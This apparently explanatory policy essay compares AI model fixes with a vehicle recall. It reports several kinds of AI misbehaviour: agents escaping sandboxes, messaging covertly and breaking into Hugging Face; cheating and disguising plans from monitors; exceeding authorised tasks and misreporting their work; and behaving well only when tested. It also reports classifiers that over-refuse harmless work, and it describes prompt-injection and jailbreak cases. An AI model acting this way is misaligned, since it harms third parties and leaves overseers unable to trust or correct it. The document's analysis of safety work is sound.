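Anthropic retrained a safety classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic published the percentage without saying how many attempts it was based on or how varied they were. A small failure rate also matters more when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The true risk is probably lower, because real attempts are not independent and Anthropic monitors accounts for signs of misuse. Still, the classifier is a mitigation rather than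 a repair, because the underlying model can do everything it could before.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of its regulator's opinion, and it is awkward for the regulator because the praise seems to include the safeguards that the Amazon researchers had bypassed. Amazon helped review the original report, but Anthropic does not say that it tested the repair.

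The fix was far easier to deliver than the Jeep's. Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so users didn't have to install anything, and each received the new classifier when they regained access.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though it gives no figure. Even before the order, the company had set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably innocent. The extra refusals partly support Moussouris's earlier warning that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would weaken the model for defenders.

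Such caution can hurt defenders in an emergency. Five senators wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) that after OpenAI's agents broke into a company's network in July, the company had to investigate with a Chinese model because an American one refused too much of the work. The senators did not name the American model, so their example illustrates a problem with cautious safeguards in general rather than with Anthropic's new classifier.

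### Whether using a model means exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The Commerce Department can send one without the public consultation that a general rule requires. Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about exports to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the letters usually concern dealings with specific customers who may be involved in weapons programmes, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

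Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited two legal grounds. The first was 50 U.S.C. 4817, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thought the model's hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but it knew of no precedent for using that regulation to restrict every foreigner in the world.

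It is unclear whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question into its model. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

- **The weights**, the numbers that make up the trained model. These fit export law best, but they stay on the company's servers. Controlling them would affect mainly Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including people needed for the repair.
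- **The outputs.** Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack.
- **Access to the running model**, whatever the user asks it.

Lutnick's letter seems to have asserted control over access, where the legal case is weakest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concentrates on the rule that a company exports technology if it "releases" the technology or its source code to a foreign national, even inside the United States. But in 2016 the Commerce Department explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code.

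The department could reply that users can copy a model without seeing inside it. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing ordinary software. The rule on releases to foreigners excludes object code, the version that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make access to a model a controlled release. The analogy is fair, though a court might find distillation a more practical threat.

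The department's past guidance supports the critics. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. An unfinished bill is weak evidence of what an older statute means, but the advisory opinions are stronger evidence.

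The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless found the government's case persuasive. Loveless (2026) argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that the cautious course is to stop a possible leak first and settle the technical argument later. That is a good reason to give some agency an emergency power, but it does not show whether Congress gave this one to the Commerce Department.

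Four House members, two from each party, also raised a procedural objection. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) contains their twelve questions to Lutnick, including whether the department had followed the interagency review and public notice process that section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and none was required. He was describing the usual practice for "is informed" letters, so his answer did not settle whether section 4817 requires more.

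A court might have decided these questions after Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. But the government lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the reason for an urgent ruling.

A valid order could still be bad policy. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department in the 1990s, warned in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls drive buyers to foreign products and loose ones let rivals acquire American technology. He expected Anthropic to satisfy the government with better defences, but doubted that any such fix would be permanent.

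### The order beside the Jeep recall

| | Jeep, 2015 | Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal trigger | Suspected safety defect; the regulator requested a recall | Risk that foreign military intelligence would use the model; the government imposed a licence requirement |
| Published reasons | Recall filings, the company's chronology and the regulator's summaries | No official explanation at the time; reporters obtained the letter |
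| Chance to respond | Two days between the request and the company's decision, with a statutory hearing before any order | A few hours before the order, then daily talks |
| Proof of repair | Outside tests, a review by the regulator and public counts of repaired cars | The company's own figure and its summary of government tests |
| End | Inquiry closed after about six months, with written findings | Controls lifted after 18 days, without published criteria |

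The most important difference from a vehicle recall is the legal trigger. Under vehicle law, the test is whether a product is unreasonably dangerous, whoever might be hurt. Lutnick's letter was instead based on the nationality of the model's users. Americans, including any criminals with the same jailbreak, lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have obeyed the letter and kept offering Americans the unrepaired model. The order therefore worked as a recall partly by accident. Developers now have a reason to build nationality checks, and if a company that had them received a similar letter, a flawed model might stay in use across the United States.

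The order of the restorations fits this reading. Mythos 5, the less protected model, returned first, to organisations the government trusted, while the public version stayed offline for four more days. That order makes more sense for a regulator worried about who the users are than for one worried about a defect.

Anthropic also had less protection against a mistaken decision than a carmaker, which can see and answer NHTSA's case before any order. Lutnick's letter took effect immediately and gave no details of the alleged danger. The advantage of acting this way was speed, as Fable 5 was offline the same day officials first contacted Anthropic.

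Nobody outside the talks can say exactly what ended the controls. The new classifier is the most obvious explanation, and the one Anthropic's account suggests. On 12 June, however, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The government could have met that condition without any change to Fable 5. Anthropic's promise of closer cooperation on future releases may also have played a part, as may criticism of the government from Congress and the security industry. The House members had asked for the criteria on 18 June, and in August the five senators were still asking how the administration decides to lift a restriction.

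### Whether the order produced the repair

The timing is stronger evidence that government pressure led to the fix here than it is for the Jeep, whose patch came out before the regulator had requested anything. If Sacks is right, Anthropic declined to fix or withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June, but it had a new classifier ready by the end of the month. The company says it trained the classifier in close cooperation with the government. Anthropic also considered the blocked behaviour low-risk, so it would have had little reason to hurry without the order.

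Anthropic updates its classifiers routinely and might have closed this gap eventually without the order. But the order made delay cost far more than retraining a classifier. Unlike a carmaker fighting a recall, Anthropic earned nothing from its newest models until the government lifted the order, and it had already filed confidentially to go public.

Pressure that strong can also lead to a repair that isn't worth the disruption. Customers lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks and then got back a more obstructive version. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, this was done to block something that other models would do anyway. If the administration had evidence of a graver danger, the disruption is easier to justify. Published findings from a regulator would help outsiders choose between these views, but there were none in this case.

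The government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Rozenshtein noted reports that the administration had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether "objective national security concerns" had driven the decision.

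Some evidence suggests that hostility toward Anthropic was not the officials' only motive. Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak, had a large financial stake in Anthropic's success. Sacks said publicly that the problem should be easy to resolve, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. Officials also persuaded OpenAI, which was not in a comparable fight with the Pentagon, to limit its next release. Hostility could still have made officials quicker to believe the worst about Fable 5.

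Fiat Chrysler was also in trouble with its regulator in 2015, so neither case reveals much about how the government would treat a company in good standing. The Fable 5 case does show that a private report to officials can lead to the withdrawal of a hosted model within days, and that its developer can then produce at least a narrow mitigation within weeks. It can't show how often either will happen.

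### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute came from the lack of any agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for
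- ease of weaponisation, or how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily someone could obtain the technique

The Amazon finding would score low on capability gain by Anthropic's tests. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would score high on breadth. Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June, but it expects someone eventually will.

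Two of the criteria, the expertise an attacker needs and how accessible the relevant knowledge is, resemble factors that NHTSA proposed in 2016 and then dropped. Capability gain has no counterpart there, since nobody would excuse a flaw in a Jeep just because a Ford had the same one. The criterion makes more sense for AI, where the harm comes from what a user learns or makes, and blocking one source does little if others remain. But the baseline rises with each new model, so a jailbreak that scores high today could score low next year without becoming less dangerous, because competitors have released equally capable models with weak safeguards.

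The proposal also lacks a threshold for withdrawing a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example, a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, sets a very high bar. The company has opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The severity scale could help a regulator and a developer argue about the same facts, but a developer that scores its own failures has an interest in low scores.

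### Later use of the power

On 26 June, the day of the partial relief for Mythos 5, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and called the limit a short-term step. The arrangement resembles the voluntary recalls common in the car industry. OpenAI had good reason to agree, since a competitor had just lost its two newest models.

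Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. When asked how the government could get the next developer to take part, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already concluded that developers needed the government's permission to release a leading model. That overstates the law, but a developer planning a release might sensibly act as if it were true.

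In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) objected that the government had no standard process for judging such risks and no proportionate remedies. The senators asked for both in August, including notice to the company, a chance to submit technical evidence and a way to appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability too dangerous to release.

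They cited restrictions only on Anthropic's two models and GPT-5.6. They described no similar order after the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, although it had a real victim. An export licence would have done little against agents that escaped from an internal test, because there was no foreign customer to cut off and no jailbreak for a classifier to block.

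## Which AI failures can be patched

Anthropic was able to bring Fable 5 back within three weeks because a classifier could block the behaviour that Amazon's researchers had demonstrated. Other AI failures need different remedies, depending on their cause. They may come from a fault in the ordinary software around a model, the way the model responds to an attacker's text, an unwanted behaviour learned in training, such as flattering users, or a dangerous ability that people could misuse. The hardest case is misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims its developers did not intend.

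For each failure, the table gives the answers to the five questions about an available fix. The answers are for a model that the developer runs on its own servers, so a new version reaches every user at once.

| Failure | Does a remedy exist? | Can it reach products in use? | Does it cover the whole weakness? | Can outsiders verify it? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault around the model | Yes, a patch | Yes, within days | Usually | Yes, by repeating the attack | Developer |
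| Jailbreak or prompt injection | Mitigations | Yes | No | Partly, by trying new attacks | Developer, and users whose harmless requests it refuses |
| Unwanted behaviour | Further training | Yes, in a new version of the model | Seldom | Partly, with tests the model may recognise | Developer |
| Dangerous capability | Limits on access | Yes | No, the ability remains | Partly | Developer, and legitimate users who lose access |
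| Misalignment | No proven cure; containment or withholding | Yes | Unknown | Not reliably | Developer, through delay |

A tester can describe and count an unwanted behaviour, whereas misalignment is a possible cause of many such behaviours, including some that nobody has seen yet. An agent that cheats on a task may have learned one bad trick, or it may generally prioritise its score over its instructions, and a single episode can fit either explanation.

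### Faults in the software around a model

People reach a model through ordinary software, such as login systems, web servers and e-mail connections, and engineers can patch that software. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the testers found. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent itself, and the whole attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

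Private researchers have had similar results. The security firm Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that could have exposed users' Gmail data, and OpenAI patched it, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025). In June 2026 another firm, Zenity, showed that an attacker could plant a hidden agent in a victim's account and send it instructions by e-mail. SecurityWeek reports that the flaw was disclosed on 4 June and fixed on 8 June.

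Nobody ordered these repairs, and CAISI worked with OpenAI under a voluntary agreement. As with the DNS and Tesla repairs, the fix was software that cost little to deliver. These cases overrepresent successful repairs, because companies and security firms like to announce flaws that have already been fixed.

CAISI's attack was only partly a software attack. OpenAI could permanently fix the two software flaws, which stopped the attack from working, but the hijacking technique relied on a weakness in how models process text.

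### Why a trained model has no faulty line

The Jeep's radio had a port open by mistake, and an engineer could find the setting and change it. A language model has no equivalent setting for most of what it does. It consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In training, a program compares the model's output with the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. A model that obeys instructions found in e-mails does so because of many weights, not a rule somebody wrote, and most of those weights also affect other things it does.

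A developer usually corrects a model by training it further on examples of better behaviour. This training makes the model more likely to behave well on similar inputs, but it does not guarantee anything about inputs unlike the examples. It can also change behaviour the developer wanted to keep.

One partial exception involves refusals. Researchers have found a pattern in some models' internal activity that largely controls whether the model refuses a request, and they can strengthen or weaken it directly. But this is less precise than correcting a line of code, because it affects refusals in general, including refusals of harmless requests.

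### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read while working for somebody else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's AI to approve it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published the article in December 2025 to warn security professionals against likening prompt injection to SQL injection.

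In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model, however, receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what follows. Developers can mark which parts are data and train the model to ignore orders there, but the model has no built-in boundary between the two. David C therefore thinks it very possible that developers will never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

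OpenAI came to much the same view two weeks later. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's AI-powered web browser, says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". To find weaknesses before criminals do, OpenAI trained a model to attack the browser's agent. The attacking model drafts a malicious message, sees in a simulation how the agent would respond, and revises the message. In one test it planted an e-mail in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and gave it to all Atlas users.

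With a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, so it aims to make serious ones rare and difficult to find. There is some evidence that developers can do this. Starting in May 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeatedly attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse while OpenAI strengthened them. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, some by correcting how it enforced its policies and others by retraining classifiers. According to OpenAI, by the end a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and developing it set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they succeeded.

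A developer benefits if people believe that nobody can fix its product, because they will then expect less of the developer. The cyber agency has no such interest, so its agreement makes the claim more credible. Even if nobody can fix the model, it may still be possible to prevent the harm. David C recommends limiting what an AI system can do with ordinary software that an attacker cannot persuade. He endorses the rule that while a model is reading a stranger's text, it should have no more power than the stranger would. An assistant under that rule could read the malicious e-mail but could not send a resignation letter. It also couldn't do much of what people want an assistant to do with their e-mail, so the remedy is available but many users would not tolerate it. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

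### Training against unwanted behaviour

Some unwanted behaviour becomes much rarer with further training. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They wanted to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user, so they taught two OpenAI models to reason about written principles against such actions before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training material, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

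That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction, but still only a mitigation, since some covert actions remained. Some of the improvement may also have been better behaviour under observation. The models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, awareness of a test made covert actions less common, and unawareness made them more common.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could develop such training by themselves. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents saw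 their scores on three to five public tests but not the test questions. A separate evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on a further test the agents did not know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations of up to five turns with an AI auditor looking for bad behaviour, the retrained models did better on almost every failure. The best automated methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, but the comparison was hardly fair because the researchers had up to eight hours and one attempt each, while the winning automated method was the best of about 150.

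The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, so if the method holds up, money will seldom be a reason to leave a known behaviour unfixed. But the improvements were often partial. In two runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive further training for other purposes, which they would have to do in a commercial model. They also warn that reducing one failure can make another worse. Two of the three researchers have ties to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, although the team has published its code and tests for others to check.

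They also found that when the agents trained a model against only one test of a failure, the improvement did not generalise to other tests. A developer that responds to a security demonstration by training away exactly the behaviour researchers showed may likewise be training against only one test.

A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could manipulate the evaluation.

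### When the model recognises the test

After the Jeep patch, Valasek and Miller scanned a car and found that the ports were no longer open. That was strong evidence of a repair, because a port does not close for a scan and reopen afterwards. A passed test is weaker evidence that an AI model has been repaired, because a model that detects the test may behave well during it and badly elsewhere.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests. It misbehaves at rate q in those and at rate p in the tests it takes for real work. The tester will measure

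r × q + (1 − r) × p.

If the model recognises 95 percent of the tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 20 percent of the rest, the tester will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1 percent. The rate in real use could be twenty times that.

Even without this problem, a model that passes n independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. After 300 tests with no failures, that upper limit is 1 percent, or 10,000 failures in a million tasks.

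The dispute over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is about evidence of this kind. OpenAI drew on its experience of the Hugging Face break-in that summer to test whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did.

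*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a model pretending to be aligned could pass many of the published tests. In this test, OpenAI had hidden an extra answer in the software around a task as bait, and a capable model might recognise the bait. Transformer reported that Astra was remarkably aware of when it was being evaluated. It was also harder to monitor than earlier models and could alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information.

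In simulations by the UK's AISI, however, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI and AISI used different set-ups, so both results can be right, but they point in opposite directions on a similar question, whether the model exceeds its permissions. A buyer who saw only OpenAI's figure would wrongly conclude that the problem had been solved.

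Testers can make a test look more like ordinary work, read the model's reasoning, or monitor the model in actual use. Chen and colleagues rejected training methods that made their larger models more aware of being evaluated. These precautions help, but each works only if the model hasn't learned to get around it.

### Dangerous capabilities and published weights

A model's skill at finding software flaws is not a defect. The same skill helps a defender repair a network and a criminal break into it, so removing it would make the product worse for both. Developers therefore mostly leave the capability in place and restrict who can use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as able to find new vulnerabilities and attack well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger protections against abuse as part of preparing the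 model for release.

These restrictions work only while the developer controls the computers running the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run a copy. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's planned open-weight model to allow more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI released the model the following month.

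An authority could order the developer to stop distributing a dangerous open-weight model and order websites to remove it. That would slow new downloads but would not affect existing copies, which users can duplicate and share without telling anyone. Releasing an improved version would not help much either. Jeep owners wanted the repair because they were the ones in danger, but someone who keeps a model to misuse it has good reason to refuse an update. That person can also remove the classifiers and retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

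A developer can address a dangerous capability in an open-weight model only before publishing it. Restrictions on hosted models also lose some of their value once an open model can do the same things. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that open models will soon match the abilities used in that summer's break-in.

### What OpenAI repaired after the Hugging Face break-in

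In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately, in isolated virtual computers without internet access. They found ways to reach the internet and leave one another messages, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, they were mainly looking for answers to the test. Most of the tasks they discussed were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

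OpenAI had already tried to fix part of the problem. After an outage on 4 July, its security team closed a known route through an internal service, removed exposed passwords and keys, and rebuilt the service. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found other ways to reach the internet and communicate. Repairing the known hole had not removed the agents' tendency to look for others. The people leading the response did not yet know how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in late May.

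The company later went further, isolating risky work more strictly, cutting off more of its systems from the internet and tightening control of the models' weights. It extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. According to OpenAI, the monitors it was using by August would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. The company also set clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run. CyberScoop reported that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June but the run had continued.

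Engineers can test these defences by attacking them, and they have found gaps. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past its restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reported that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause any activity that triggered the most severe alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company may not have classed the September alert as one of the most severe, but the delay suggests that the monitoring worked better than the response.

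OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models for 11 days and set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped their isolation and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI patched, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI found no easy route the agents could have used without its monitors noticing.

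Outsiders have checked some of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the two months in which the behaviour developed and most of a second intrusion into OpenAI's own network, which lasted until 19 July. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported that the same groups found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in October. The new vulnerabilities are worrying, but outside verification is supposed to find such problems.

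There is much less evidence that OpenAI has repaired the behaviour. Its investigation found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved in the incident, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. The company quarantined that model. It is training newer ones to stop when a task is impossible, to distrust orders from unknown agents and to stay within their permissions on long tasks. Astra's perfect score on the test built from the incident is consistent with a repair, but the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently because of it. OpenAI warned that "future incidents may not resemble this one".

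The company's practice is probably the best guide to how far it trusts the new training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, explains that the company relies heavily on isolation during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It now trains its leading models without live internet access. When the European Commission asked that month how OpenAI had changed its safety practices, the company could list all these measures, but it would have found it harder to show that its models no longer tend to behave as they did in July.

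### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking, and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

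By Mint's account, the model had also become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Persistence is useful, but a model trained to keep going may also proceed without asking when the next step requires permission it does not have. Because both behaviors came from the same training, engineers could not be sure that removing the overreach would leave the persistence unchanged.

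OpenAI could withhold the model at once, as a carmaker might cancel a launch, and doing so protected the public from that model completely. Withholding is not a patch, because the model's behavior does not change, and it does not protect a company whose own staff keep using the model. It is also possible only if tests reveal the problem before release, so a model that behaved well in the tests and badly afterwards would have been released.

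No authority ordered OpenAI to give up its major launch. The company was under investigation and had just paused its training, so it had more reason than usual to be careful, but it made the decision based on its own tests. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the new model's better spreadsheets and slides but gives no figure for how well it stays within its authorised task. OpenAI evidently decided that seven weeks of further work had been enough. Customers have to take that largely on trust, without the kind of regulator's review that a Jeep owner could have relied on.

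### Whether repeated fixes add up to safety

One view is that AI will become safe enough the way other software has. People bank online with browsers that have always had flaws, because companies keep finding and fixing them. OpenAI made this argument for Atlas, calling testing real systems, responding to failures and releasing fixes "a well-worn path to stronger protection". The work with the UK's AISI supports this view. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it credits new training techniques, so this is weaker evidence that repeated fixes work.

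On this view, no single fix has to be complete. If training, monitoring and isolation each miss one dangerous action in ten, and their failures are independent, only one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't refute this, because OpenAI had not applied several of its usual safeguards to those tests. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers could cut the models' attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

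But the failures may not be independent. A model that has learned to hide its intentions could pass its safety training, mislead the monitor and wait for a gap in its isolation. The history of ordinary software is also less encouraging than it first appears. David C writes that SQL injection became rare after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults and approaches. Programmers got rid of most of it by adopting tools that kept commands and data apart. Blocking malicious phrases one at a time would never have done that, and nobody has yet found an equivalent of those tools for language models.

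The opposing view is that fixing a demonstrated behaviour can hide the underlying problem. Suppose a developer penalises a model in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by cheating in ways the monitor misses. Either way, the monitor catches less cheating. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, another LessWrong post, suggests that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign for a similar reason. This suspicion is hard to test because good behaviour would look the same, but it is more plausible for a model that can disguise its reasoning.

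A narrow fix may also end the pressure for a broader one. Once the demonstration stops working, journalists have less to report and the regulator can close its case. The Jeep recall closed the remote route in, but a year later the car's internal network still accepted forged messages. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic blocked one reported technique, although Anthropic expected others. After the Hugging Face break-in, however, the pressure continued. OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity, told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, paused training again and abandoned a launch. Further incidents kept the subject in the news that autumn, so it is hard to know what OpenAI would have done if its first repairs had appeared to work.

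Much of the disagreement depends on whether the failures that developers miss will be noticed while they are still small. Missed software flaws usually are, because someone eventually finds or exploits them and the maker issues another patch. Prompt injection may be similar where a model has limited permissions, since a successful attack does limited damage and leaves evidence. The comparison is weakest for misalignment. The signs at OpenAI appeared in May, but the company did not understand them until its agents had broken into another company.
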